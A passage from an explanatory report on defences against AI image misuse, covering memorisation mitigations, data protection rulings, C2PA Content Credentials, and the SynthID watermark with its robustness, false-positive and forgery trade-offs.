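Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest measure against memorisation, and many developers already do it. Nasr and colleagues tested it on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 thumbnail pictures. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates, the number of training pictures reproduced among about a million generated ones fell by only 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect on web-scale collections, where repetition is more extreme. Removing duplicates does not protect unusual pictures that appear only once, and it misses pictures that share a layout but differ in detail, which are the source of Webster's template copies.

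Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one photograph can affect a trained model. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with a particular photograph in the collection and once without it. The training is differentially private if no resulting model is much more likely in one case than in the other. Someone who studies the finished model then cannot be confident that the photograph was in the collection, let alone reproduce it. The privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), limits the difference in likelihood to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. The factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. When ε is 50, it is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, so the guarantee is meaningless in practice.

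Differentially private training limits how much any one picture can change the model and adds random noise to every update. A stronger privacy guarantee (a smaller ε) requires more noise, which destroys fine detail along with private information. Nasr and colleagues could not train their small models with this method at all, even with ε around 50. Other researchers had trained small diffusion models this way without much loss of quality, but photorealistic generators are far harder to train privately.

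The guarantee also covers only one picture at a time. For someone with $k$ copies or photographs in the collection, the factor rises to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 for ten copies at $\varepsilon = 1$. The protection is therefore weakest for repeated pictures unless the developer removes the duplicates first.

### Removing a person from a trained model

The only certain way to remove someone's photographs from a model is to retrain it without them, which costs millions of dollars for a large model. Developers can instead briefly train the existing model further so that the person's name produces a generic face. This is cheap, but it may also distort the faces the model generates for people with similar names, and the information may remain in the model. Minh Pham and colleagues showed in 2023 that several such methods had not fully removed the concepts they targeted. The check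 that Alper and colleagues built could help auditors test whether a removal works for ordinary requests, but it would not find information that only an unusual request brings out.

Removal also needs somebody to ask for it, name by name, and it does not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Invisible changes to one's own photographs

People can also alter photographs before posting them, using software such as PhotoGuard, which Hadi Salman and colleagues at MIT published in 2023. It makes tiny changes to the pixels that people hardly notice. The changes distort the compressed version of the picture that an AI image editor works from, so the edited picture comes out wrong. Glaze, from the University of Chicago, alters images in a similar way to stop models from learning an artist's style.

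These changes work best against the models for which the software calculated them. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues tested popular tools that protect artists' styles and found that simple, ordinary image processing was enough to defeat them. Someone who wants to misuse a posted photograph can also save it and wait for a better editor, so protection chosen once in 2023 must still work against the models of 2026. Nobody can protect the pictures that friends, schools and employers have already posted. Salman's team argued that the approach would need support from the companies that make the models.

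### What data protection law offers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to train on it. The person can ask what the company holds, object to its use and in some cases demand deletion. These rights are hard to use against a training set of billions of pictures, because the person has to suspect that their photograph is there and the company has to find it. Deleting the file does not change a model already trained on it.

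Whether EU data protection law applies to a finished model depends partly on whether personal data can be extracted from it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. A developer therefore has a legal advantage if it can show that its model has not memorised images of people.

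Regulators have had more success with future training than with existing models. The Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent Grok Bot had gathered, and X confirmed in November that it had paused this training, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The case concerned personal information in general, not photographs specifically.

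In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada ruled in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) that a generated image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even if what it shows never happened. X and xAI argued that their users, who wrote the requests, were the ones using the information. The regulator disagreed because the companies had built the tool and ran it commercially. It held that they needed express consent from the people shown, and both companies admitted they had no process for getting it. xAI's privacy assessment had rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk.

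The regulator recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused and pointed to new filters. The regulator could not compel them, so it recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne then called for powers to fine companies and give binding orders, according to a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

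Regulators can already use the GDPR to stop a company from processing personal data. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2026), temporarily imposed such a ban on the company behind Clothoff, an app that makes nude pictures from ordinary photographs. According to Digital Policy Alert, the order covered Italian users' data and was based on the GDPR's rules on lawful and fair processing, accountability and privacy by design. But the company is based in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian order is hard to enforce.

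The GDPR also exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes. It may therefore not cover someone who uses an open-weight model at home to make a fake picture of a neighbour and shows it to nobody, but it would cover a company that offered this as a service.

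## Content Credentials, the signed record of an image's origin

Content Credentials are meant to show people who see a picture online where it came from. They are usually stored inside the image file. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the standard for them. The group launched in 2021 and draws on earlier projects by Adobe and by the BBC and Microsoft. The current version of the standard, 2.5, came out in October 2026.

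### How software signs and checks a picture

A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard first writes statements about the picture, which can cover the time, the device, the edits and any use of AI. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that every record must begin by stating whether the program created the file or opened an existing one. A standard code then shows whether a model made the whole picture or AI altered a photograph. Another code marks edits by a person.

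One statement must contain a hash of the picture, a short code that software computes from the file. A common hash function, SHA2-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and the chance that another file has the same code by accident is about 1 in $10^{77}$.

The program then hashes the statements themselves, lists those hashes in what C2PA calls a claim, and signs the claim:

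$$C=\big(h(a_1),\,h(a_2),\dots,h(a_n)\big),\qquad s=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}(C)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the statements, $h$ is the hash function, and $k$ is a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature $s$ with the matching public key. A certificate, much like the ones that secure websites use, shows whose key it is.

To check the file, a viewer's software recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record, does the same for the statements, and checks the signature. It then checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. A forger could alter the picture and update every hash to match, but could not produce the original signer's signature without the private key. If the forger signed with a different key, the record would be valid but would carry another signer's certificate. The C2PA explainer therefore treats "valid"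 and "trusted" as separate results.

### One photograph from camera to publication

Suppose a reporter photographs a flooded street with a Google Pixel 10. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) announced that the phone's camera app attaches credentials to every photograph. A designer at her newspaper then uses AI to add sky so that the picture fits a tall page, and the picture desk crops it and publishes it.

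| Step | Signer | What the new record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | the phone's camera app | a camera captured this picture; time; hash of the original |
| AI edit | the editing program | the program opened the original and altered it with AI; time; hash of the edited picture |
| Publication | the newspaper | the picture desk opened the edited version and cropped it; hash of the published file |

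Each program adds a record that refers to the previous one, so the AI edit does not erase the evidence that the picture began as a photograph. The editing program can also record which model it used, the text of the designer's request, and the exact area the AI changed, in this case a strip of sky. A reader who sees these details would know that the water in the street came from the camera.

The published file contains all three records but only the final picture, so the reader's software can recompute only the third hash. When the editing program opens the reporter's photograph, it checks the phone's record and writes the result into its own record. The newspaper's software does the same with the edited version. For the first two hashes, the reader has to trust that both programs did this properly.

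If the designer had edited the picture in a program that does not support the standard, it would no longer match the phone's record. A checker would report that the picture had changed, but not how. The newspaper could still sign the file, but according to C2PA, it would then also be vouching for the unrecorded edit.

The newspaper's signature is only useful to readers who can tell that it belongs to the newspaper. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and the news agency AFP. Being on the list does not imply a judgement of a publisher's journalism.

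### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential from a trusted issuer shows who signed the statements and that the signed parts of the file have not changed since. It does not show that the statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses, and even true statements do not establish what the picture means. Someone could photograph a screen showing an AI-made picture, and the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph. A photograph of a staged scene would also pass every check.

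In March 2024, BBC Verify launched a feature that used Content Credentials to show how it had verified its material. The same month, outside analysts found that a BBC video about gang violence in Haiti had a recycled soundtrack of gunfire dubbed over it. The BBC published a correction and muted the passage. A signature on the video would have correctly identified the BBC as its publisher, even though the gunfire audio was recycled.

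A missing credential does not prove that an image is fake. Most genuine photographs have none, because the camera does not support the standard, the owner switched the feature off, or a website deleted the data. C2PA warns against distrusting a file because it lacks a credential. The Content Credentials logo does not prove much on its own either, since anyone can paste a copy of it onto a picture that has no record, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out.

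### Reconnecting a picture with a lost record

Taking a screenshot of an image produces a new file without the signed record, and so does saving the image in some other formats. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that most upload paths also remove the record. Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph can remove it in a few seconds.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online store, where software can find it from the picture itself in two ways. One is an identification number hidden in the pixels as an invisible watermark, which survives more changes than attached data does. The other is a fingerprint, a short code based on how the picture looks. Resizing a picture changes its cryptographic hash completely but barely changes its fingerprint, so software can search the store for a close match.

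A recovered record is weaker evidence than an attached one. A resized picture no longer matches the hash in its record, so only the watermark or a resemblance links the two. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites research in which attackers crafted pictures that matched somebody else's record in this way. A picture's watermark and its record can also disagree. Someone might strip the record from an AI picture, brighten the picture in an ordinary editing program and sign the result as a human edit. The new signature would be valid even though the watermark still pointed to an AI generator. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a conflict as a useful reason to investigate. That seems right, but it helps only if somebody checks both. OpenAI's public checker looks for both in images and audio, but only for content from the company's own tools.

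### Misused and revoked certificates

The system also depends on cameras signing only what they have photographed. Nikon added credentials to its Z6 III in August 2025, and within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign other pictures. He later used AI to make an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's file format, and used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The file passed as an authentic photograph. Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported.

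Revoking a certificate works only if the viewer's software checks for revocations. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, found that the standard makes this check optional. Months after the revocation, Adobe's checker still reported the signature on an AI image from Horshack's camera as valid. Another certified checker reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

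The team also found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a file without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photograph's location outside the signed part, so the researchers could insert a false location, which a certified checker then displayed. Credentials can also expire, which matters for election records because American law requires them to be kept for 22 months. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

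Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the standard achieves none of its own security goals and should not yet be used for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is too harsh for ordinary use, because most viewers want to know whether a picture came from an AI company's software, and few forgers would fake a record to label their picture as AI-made. The warning matters more in court, where the two sides may be disputing exactly when and where a photograph was taken. The team tested versions 2.2 to 2.4 and reported that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro had adopted some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of its concerns.

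Better hardware does not remove the risk. Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines, but in August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign fabricated pictures. Google accepted the finding and said a fix was not feasible.

### Cameras, phones and generators that sign

Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Sony and Canon have since added them to some professional models, but by mid-2026 no dedicated camera had passed the conformance programme that C2PA launched in 2025 to certify products. A camera's signature may therefore pass its maker's own checker but fail in others. Sony's free certificates can sign any file, so proving that a picture came from a Sony camera requires a second, proprietary signature that only Sony's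 service can check.

Phones matter more than dedicated cameras, since they take most photographs. Google's Pixel phones and some models from the Chinese maker Vivo have certified camera apps, while Samsung has built Content Credentials into its AI photo editor. An anonymous witness with an older or cheaper phone will usually have no credential.

Support among hosted image generators is much wider. OpenAI began attaching credentials in February 2024, Google's Gemini followed in 2025, and Grok's image generator did so in April 2026, three months after users flooded X with sexualised pictures made with Grok. Black Forest Labs signs pictures made through its own Flux service, but someone running a downloaded copy of Flux can skip the signing step.

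### What platforms do with credentials

Content Credentials don't help viewers if a social network deletes or hides them. In October 2025, the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora that carried credentials and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record, according to the Post's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which it put in the video's description. The wording, "altered or synthetic content" according to Il Sole 24 Ore, was vague.

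Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month, posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. It repeated the test in March 2026 with output from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) then audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for compliance with EU law.

| Audit | Uploaded | Labelled as AI |
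|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | by 1 platform, in the description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 images and videos | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | more than 200 images and videos | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | files carrying standard AI signals | 61% |

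Labelling rates have probably risen, but by less than the table shows. The 61% covers only files that still carried a standard signal when the researchers uploaded them, while Indicator's tests also included AI content without one. The platforms and generators also differed. Indicator's two rounds of tests are easier to compare with each other, and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in the second.

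Some failures began with the generator. In March, Meta was not adding credentials to images made on meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta's Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC. This shows that the method works when the generator signs the image and the platform reads the record.

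Other failures appear deliberate. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that platforms also still strip the signals from files they have labelled. A viewer then sees a label but can't inspect the evidence behind it, and anyone who downloads the picture gets neither. The EU has required AI companies to mark their output since August 2026, but a mark is of little use to viewers if platforms remove it.

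### Privacy risks for photographers

Content Credentials can identify witnesses who want to stay anonymous, as well as forgers. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, retells a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports Content Credentials because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. She has used no AI, but the signed data in her file could lead back to her.

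The standard does not require a creator's name, and C2PA describes a human rights group removing a witness's details with software that keeps the rest of the record intact. Even without a name, if a device signs every picture with the same certificate or adds its serial number, anyone who links one picture to a person can link the others. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* traces connections between credentials and identity systems, digital wallets and outside databases. C2PA's own study of possible harms lists loss of control over personal information and the suppression of speech.

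Some of the security measures conflict with privacy. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional because the method it allows has the viewer's software ask the certificate's issuer, who could then learn whose files people are looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues say that downloading a full list of revoked certificates would avoid most of this, but the standard forbids it. The Pixel's location data was outside the signature, also for privacy, so that a photographer could delete it later. A watermark that reconnects a picture with its removed record would do so even if a witness had removed the record to protect herself.

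Good design can reduce the conflict. Lynch and Hanna say that Google manages the Pixel's certificates in a "private-by-design" way, so that nobody can link a photograph to another or to the person who took it. Photographers whose tools work differently have little way of knowing what a published file reveals.

### Whether the value grows with adoption

Supporters answer most of these complaints by saying the system is young. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) counts more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. In July 2026 TikTok joined the steering committee, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British government began a trial on some of its own content in October, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* argues that the conformance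 programme will earn confidence by making products behave predictably.

Membership is a weak measure of use, since a company can join and still publish pictures without credentials. A more concrete measure is the number of items labelled as AI-generated on TikTok, which C2PA (2026) put at more than 3 billion when the company joined the committee. But that count combines credentials with watermarks and creators' own labels, and without the total number of AI items on TikTok, the share that gets labelled can't be calculated.

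The supporters are right that adoption matters, but it matters less for judging a picture that has a credential than for judging one that lacks it. Suppose that only 2% of genuine news photographs reach viewers with a camera's credential, and that one deceptive fake in 10,000 carries a forged one. Genuine photographs are then 200 times as likely as deceptive fakes to carry a credential (0.02 divided by 0.0001). A credential is therefore strong evidence that a picture is genuine, and a newspaper or court can benefit from it long before most people use the system, provided that forgeries stay rare.

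At 2% adoption, a missing credential is almost no evidence either way, because 98% of genuine photographs and practically all fakes lack one. If 90% of genuine photographs reached viewers with their credentials, a fake would be ten times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack one. A viewer who thought that one picture in twenty was fake would then be about 34% sure that a picture without a credential was fake.

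C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned pictures less. If Content Credentials were widely adopted, people would have good reason to trust unsigned pictures less, even though about two thirds of them would still be genuine in this example. Many of the genuine ones would come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who had removed the record for their own safety.

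## SynthID and other invisible watermarks

A screenshot strips a picture of its Content Credentials but usually preserves an invisible watermark, because the watermark is part of the image data. Software changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and other software can find the pattern later. Google DeepMind launched the best-known system, SynthID, in August 2023. Google had marked just over 100 billion images and videos with it by May 2026, according to PPC Land, and more than 180 billion by October, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*.

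### How SynthID hides and finds its signal

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's paper on the system, describes two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns an almost identical one containing the watermark. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the watermark is present.

The team trains the two networks together. At each step the training program marks a picture, then randomly crops, compresses or filters both the marked and the unmarked version, and checks whether the decoder can still tell them apart. As a formula, the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$ should solve

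$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random alteration, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. An answer of +1 means marked and −1 means unmarked. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked picture below a small limit $\epsilon$.

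An older and simpler kind of watermark shows how software can find a change that nobody sees. Suppose a program raises or lowers the brightness of every pixel by half a level out of 256, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. To check a picture, the program multiplies each pixel's brightness by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results. The watermark adds 0.5 at every pixel, while the picture's own content adds positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel out. If the content varies by about 20 levels, then for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels the signal exceeds the typical noise by a factor of

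$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}=\frac{0.5\times\sqrt{262{,}144}}{20}=12.8,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change, $n$ the number of pixels and $\sigma$ the variation in the content. Noise alone would almost never produce a signal that strong.

Hiding a 64-bit message in the same picture leaves only 4,096 pixels for each bit. The factor drops to 1.6, and the program reads about 95% of the bits correctly. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area then lowers the factor to 0.8 and the share of correct bits to about 79%. SynthID is more sophisticated, since its pattern depends on the picture and its decoder was trained on damaged images, but it also has to spread a weak signal over a limited number of pixels.

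Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday alteration, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The decoder found the mark in 99.98% of marked photographs after alterations of random strength, and in 99.72% after the strongest ones. The best of the seven rival systems found its mark in 90.62% and 83.37% in the same two tests. Google was testing its own product against alterations its engineers had chosen, so these figures are evidence of how well the mark survives ordinary cropping and compression, not deliberate attacks.

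The team also tested whether people could see the mark. Outside raters looked for flaws in 1,000 AI-made pictures, some marked and some not, and SynthID added fewer visible flaws than any rival. During development, the engineers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and aimed to do no better than guessing at which was which.

### Marks placed in the starting noise

A company can also add a watermark before generating the picture. A diffusion model starts from random static, and *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) proposed hiding a pattern of rings in that static. The software converts the static into frequencies, writes the rings into the centre, converts the result back into static and generates the picture as usual. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) explains that the software checks a picture by running the generator backwards to estimate the original static, then looking for the rings.

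A ring-pattern watermark is added without altering the finished picture, and it survives cropping, rotation and added noise well. But only someone who controls the generator can check for it, and the check is slow because it means running the generator backwards. Checkers also struggle to tell one ring pattern from another, so a company cannot give each customer a separate one.

Google chose to mark finished pictures mainly for practical reasons. It has many image generators and keeps replacing them, and if each model had its own mark, each would need its own detector. Gowal and colleagues expect checks to outnumber generated pictures by several orders of magnitude, because platforms and search engines may eventually scan most of the images they handle. A slow check would therefore be expensive. Google can also update SynthID, or switch it off, without changing a generator.

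### Who uses SynthID and who can check for it

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026. InfoQ (2026) also lists Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generation company ElevenLabs as adopters, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names Apple as a future partner.

Since 7 October 2026, anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account has been able to upload a file to synthid.com, which detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Until then, most people had to use Google's Gemini or OpenAI's page, each of which detects only its own company's watermarks (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google also offers checks in Search and Chrome, which together with those in Gemini handle more than a million requests a day.

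Meta has a separate checker for pictures from its Muse Image models. In July, Reuters found that it missed some of these pictures once they had been cropped. A careful fact-checker therefore has to try several tools, and EBU Spotlight, from the European Broadcasting Union, has published a guide to them.

A positive result shows only that somebody made or edited the file with AI, which is probably less than many users assume. An invented riot and a real street with one object removed can therefore get the same result. Google says the checker can highlight which parts of a picture carry the mark, which helps to distinguish such cases. Google also warned in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits are too small to mark, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background.

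Google's chatbot Gemini has also misreported SynthID results. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) submitted the doctored White House photograph of a weeping protester to Gemini three times. Gemini answered first that Google's tools had altered it, then that it was authentic, then that Google's AI had not made it. In July Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking site, found that when users uploaded several files in one conversation, Gemini kept repeating the result for the first. Google said that month that it had fixed this. The decoder may have worked correctly, but users saw only Gemini's answers.

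### False positives

Any checker needs a threshold, and a simple design shows what moving it does. The numbers here are illustrative and are not SynthID's settings. Suppose the mark is a known string of 64 bits, and an unmarked picture matches each bit with probability one half, like a coin toss. Such a picture matches 32 bits on average. If the checker reports a mark whenever at least 52 bits match, its false positive rate is

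$$\sum_{k=52}^{64}\binom{64}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{64}\approx 2.3\times10^{-7},$$

or about 2.3 in 10 million. That makes some 230 false flags per billion unmarked images.

An undamaged marked picture, with 95% of its bits readable, would pass this test almost every time. The heavily cropped picture from the earlier example, with about 80% of its bits readable, would match 51 bits on average and often fail. The table shows the results for such pictures at other thresholds.

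| Matches required, out of 64 | False flags per billion unmarked images | Damaged marked images found |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.3 | 8% |
| 52 | 230 | 48% |
| 48 | 39,000 | 87% |
| 44 | 1.8 million | 99% |

Lowering the threshold from 52 to 48 nearly doubles the share of damaged pictures the checker finds, but also produces about 170 times as many false flags. A journalist examining ten pictures could easily accept the extra false flags, though a social network that labels every upload might not, since it would wrongly label 39,000 genuine pictures in every billion.

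However, Gowal and colleagues note that the bits decoded from real pictures do not behave like coin tosses. A decoder may output certain bits more often for some pictures, such as those of a plain sky. If pictures of some kind matched each bit with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the threshold of 52 would produce about 240,000 false flags per billion pictures, a thousand times the calculated number.

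DeepMind's team therefore prefers to measure. The decoder scores a large set of $n$ pictures known to be unmarked, and the checker then computes for each new picture $x$

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

which is roughly the share of the unmarked pictures $x_i$ whose score $s$ is at least as high. If $\rho$ is tiny, the new picture probably carries the mark. The method needs no assumption about coin tosses, but it does need a lot of pictures. With 10,000 of them $\rho$ can never fall below about 1 in 10,000, so a false positive rate of 2.3 in 10 million would take more than four million, and they would have to resemble what people actually upload. A matching comparison with marked pictures allows the checker to answer "unsure" in doubtful cases.

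Two weeks after Google opened its site, Full Fact (2026) found that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the false positive rate were 100 times the 2.3 in 10 million above, Full Fact would have had to check about 220,000 genuine pictures to expect five false flags. More likely, either the pictures had been edited with AI without the politicians' knowledge, or the decoder reacted to something the pictures had in common.

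### Invisibility, robustness, capacity and security

Ideally, a watermark is invisible, survives ordinary handling of the image, carries a message long enough to be useful, and is impossible for anyone else to add. Improving any one of these properties usually makes another worse.

In the brightness example, changing pixels by a full level instead of half a level would let the program read about 95% of the bits even after the crop. But the pattern might then show in a clear sky or a logo. Among the systems that DeepMind's team tested, StegaStamp resisted several kinds of damage extremely well but left the most visible flaws. Pictures with large flat areas are so hard to mark invisibly that the team suggests leaving some of them unmarked.

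Capacity is the number of bits in the message. A company that wants to record which customer made a picture needs many bits, and the version of SynthID for partners carries 136. One method that marks the starting noise could hold up to 2,500, according to a survey by researchers at Queen's University in Canada, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity*. Spreading the signal over more bits weakens each one, and checking a picture against more codes raises the chance of a false match. If the checker in the 64-bit example compared every picture with the codes of 1,000 customers, false flags would rise from 230 per billion to about 230,000.

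Security against forgery conflicts with robustness, because a decoder that accepts damaged genuine marks may also accept imperfect fakes. DeepMind's team makes each mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark copied from one picture should fail on another. Requirements like this use up some of the invisible change the encoder can make to a picture.

Google can improve the SynthID decoder at any time, but billions of pictures already carry earlier versions of the watermark, and any weakness in those versions will remain.

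### Removing a watermark

Determined attackers can remove most invisible watermarks. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that watermarks made of small changes to pixels can be removed. A generative model can redraw a picture so that it looks the same but has new fine detail, and after enough redrawing no test can reliably tell whether the original had such a watermark. In the paper's experiments on four watermarking systems, redrawing worked better than earlier removal methods. The proof does not cover watermarks that influence what a picture shows, such as its layout, and the paper recommends that developers move to those.

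*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader result about strong watermarks, meaning those that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without clearly spoiling the output. Such watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still good and can make random changes that often keep it good. Many small changes then lead to a version that is as good as the original but no longer carries the mark. Both assumptions are plausible for pictures and become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. The theorem does not imply that removal is quick, however, and a company could still make it slow enough to deter most people.

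In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada showed with their tool UnMarker that watermarks can also be removed in practice. UnMarker needs no information about how a mark works, and the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* calls it the first practical tool of its kind. In tests for *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), a checker found even the Tree-Ring mark, which is placed in the starting noise, in only 18% of pictures after UnMarker combined with slight cropping, and in 56% after treatment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that anyone could use.

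Developers have responded with new designs, such as *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), which combines a mark in the picture's content with one in its finer detail to withstand UnMarker, though attackers will presumably adapt to that too.

There is less evidence on SynthID itself. *MarkNull* (2026) reported that SynthID resisted a simpler attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The test used 20 pictures from one Google model, so even an attack that worked on all 20 would show only that its true success rate is probably above about 85%. The researchers also had to rely on Gemini's answers to tell whether the watermark was still there. Given the theory, SynthID probably is vulnerable to the more advanced attacks, but their exact success rates are uncertain.

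*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an attack can erase a watermark and still leave signs of tampering that forensic software can find. A platform could treat these signs as a warning, but it would need to be sure that ordinary editing does not leave similar ones, or it would flag innocent photographers.

### What developers reply

DeepMind's team accepts that perfect security is impossible and tries to make attacks harder. The encoder and decoder run on Google's servers, so attackers cannot study them directly, and Google can limit how many checks one person makes. The public site weakens this protection a little, since attackers can use it to check whether they have removed a watermark. The compulsory login, which Simons criticised, may help Google spot people who run thousands of checks.

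Companies also reply that the attacks matter less than they seem to, because most people never try to remove a watermark. This is a good argument for the billions of harmless pictures, but people most need to identify the deceptive ones. There is some evidence that it holds for those too. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell whose watermark was still readable after people had screenshotted it and shared it across several platforms. Many hoaxers are apparently careless or do not know that the watermark exists, but more will learn about it as the public checkers become better known.

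OpenAI attaches Content Credentials as well as SynthID. A careless hoaxer therefore has to get rid of both.

### Forged marks on genuine photographs

Forging a watermark on a genuine photograph can do more harm than removing one from a fake. The forged mark leads a trusted checker to report that AI made or edited the photograph, whereas a fake without its mark only joins the huge number of unmarked images.

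Suppose a bystander photographs soldiers shooting prisoners, and an ally of the soldiers circulates a copy with a forged watermark. Anyone who uploads the copy to a public checker gets a result suggesting that the photograph is AI-generated, which appears to clear the soldiers. This result is more credible than a bare denial from an interested party because it seems to come from Google. If forgeries are rare, a positive result is strong evidence of AI use. But if half of all fake photographs of atrocities carry a watermark and one in ten genuine ones carries a forged watermark, a fake is only five times as likely as a genuine photograph to carry one (0.5 divided by 0.1). A viewer who had thought the bystander's photograph equally likely to be fake or genuine should then still see a one in six chance that it is genuine.

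Forgery succeeds against several research designs. In tests reported in *PGID* (2026), existing systems that add the watermark during generation accepted nearly 100% of forged pictures as genuinely marked, though the paper's proposed defence lowered that rate. SynthID works differently. In April 2026 a software developer said he could remove SynthID from pictures and insert it into others. Google denied this, and Weatherbed's answer in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* was "Kind of, but not really."

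Google could also keep fingerprints of the pictures that its models generate and accept a mark only if the picture matches one of them. A mark forged onto a real photograph would then be rejected, because the photograph would match no stored fingerprint. Gowal and colleagues found that storage costs and false matches grow with the size of the database, so Google would have to delete fingerprints after a time.

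No database can help when the watermark is genuine but misleading. A relative of one of the prisoners might use Google's AI to sharpen the blurred photograph before posting it. The checker would correctly report that the photograph was made or edited with AI, and the soldiers' defenders could quote that result word for word. The best rebuttal is the unedited original, if the photographer kept it and dares to come forward.

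### Models whose users can leave the mark out
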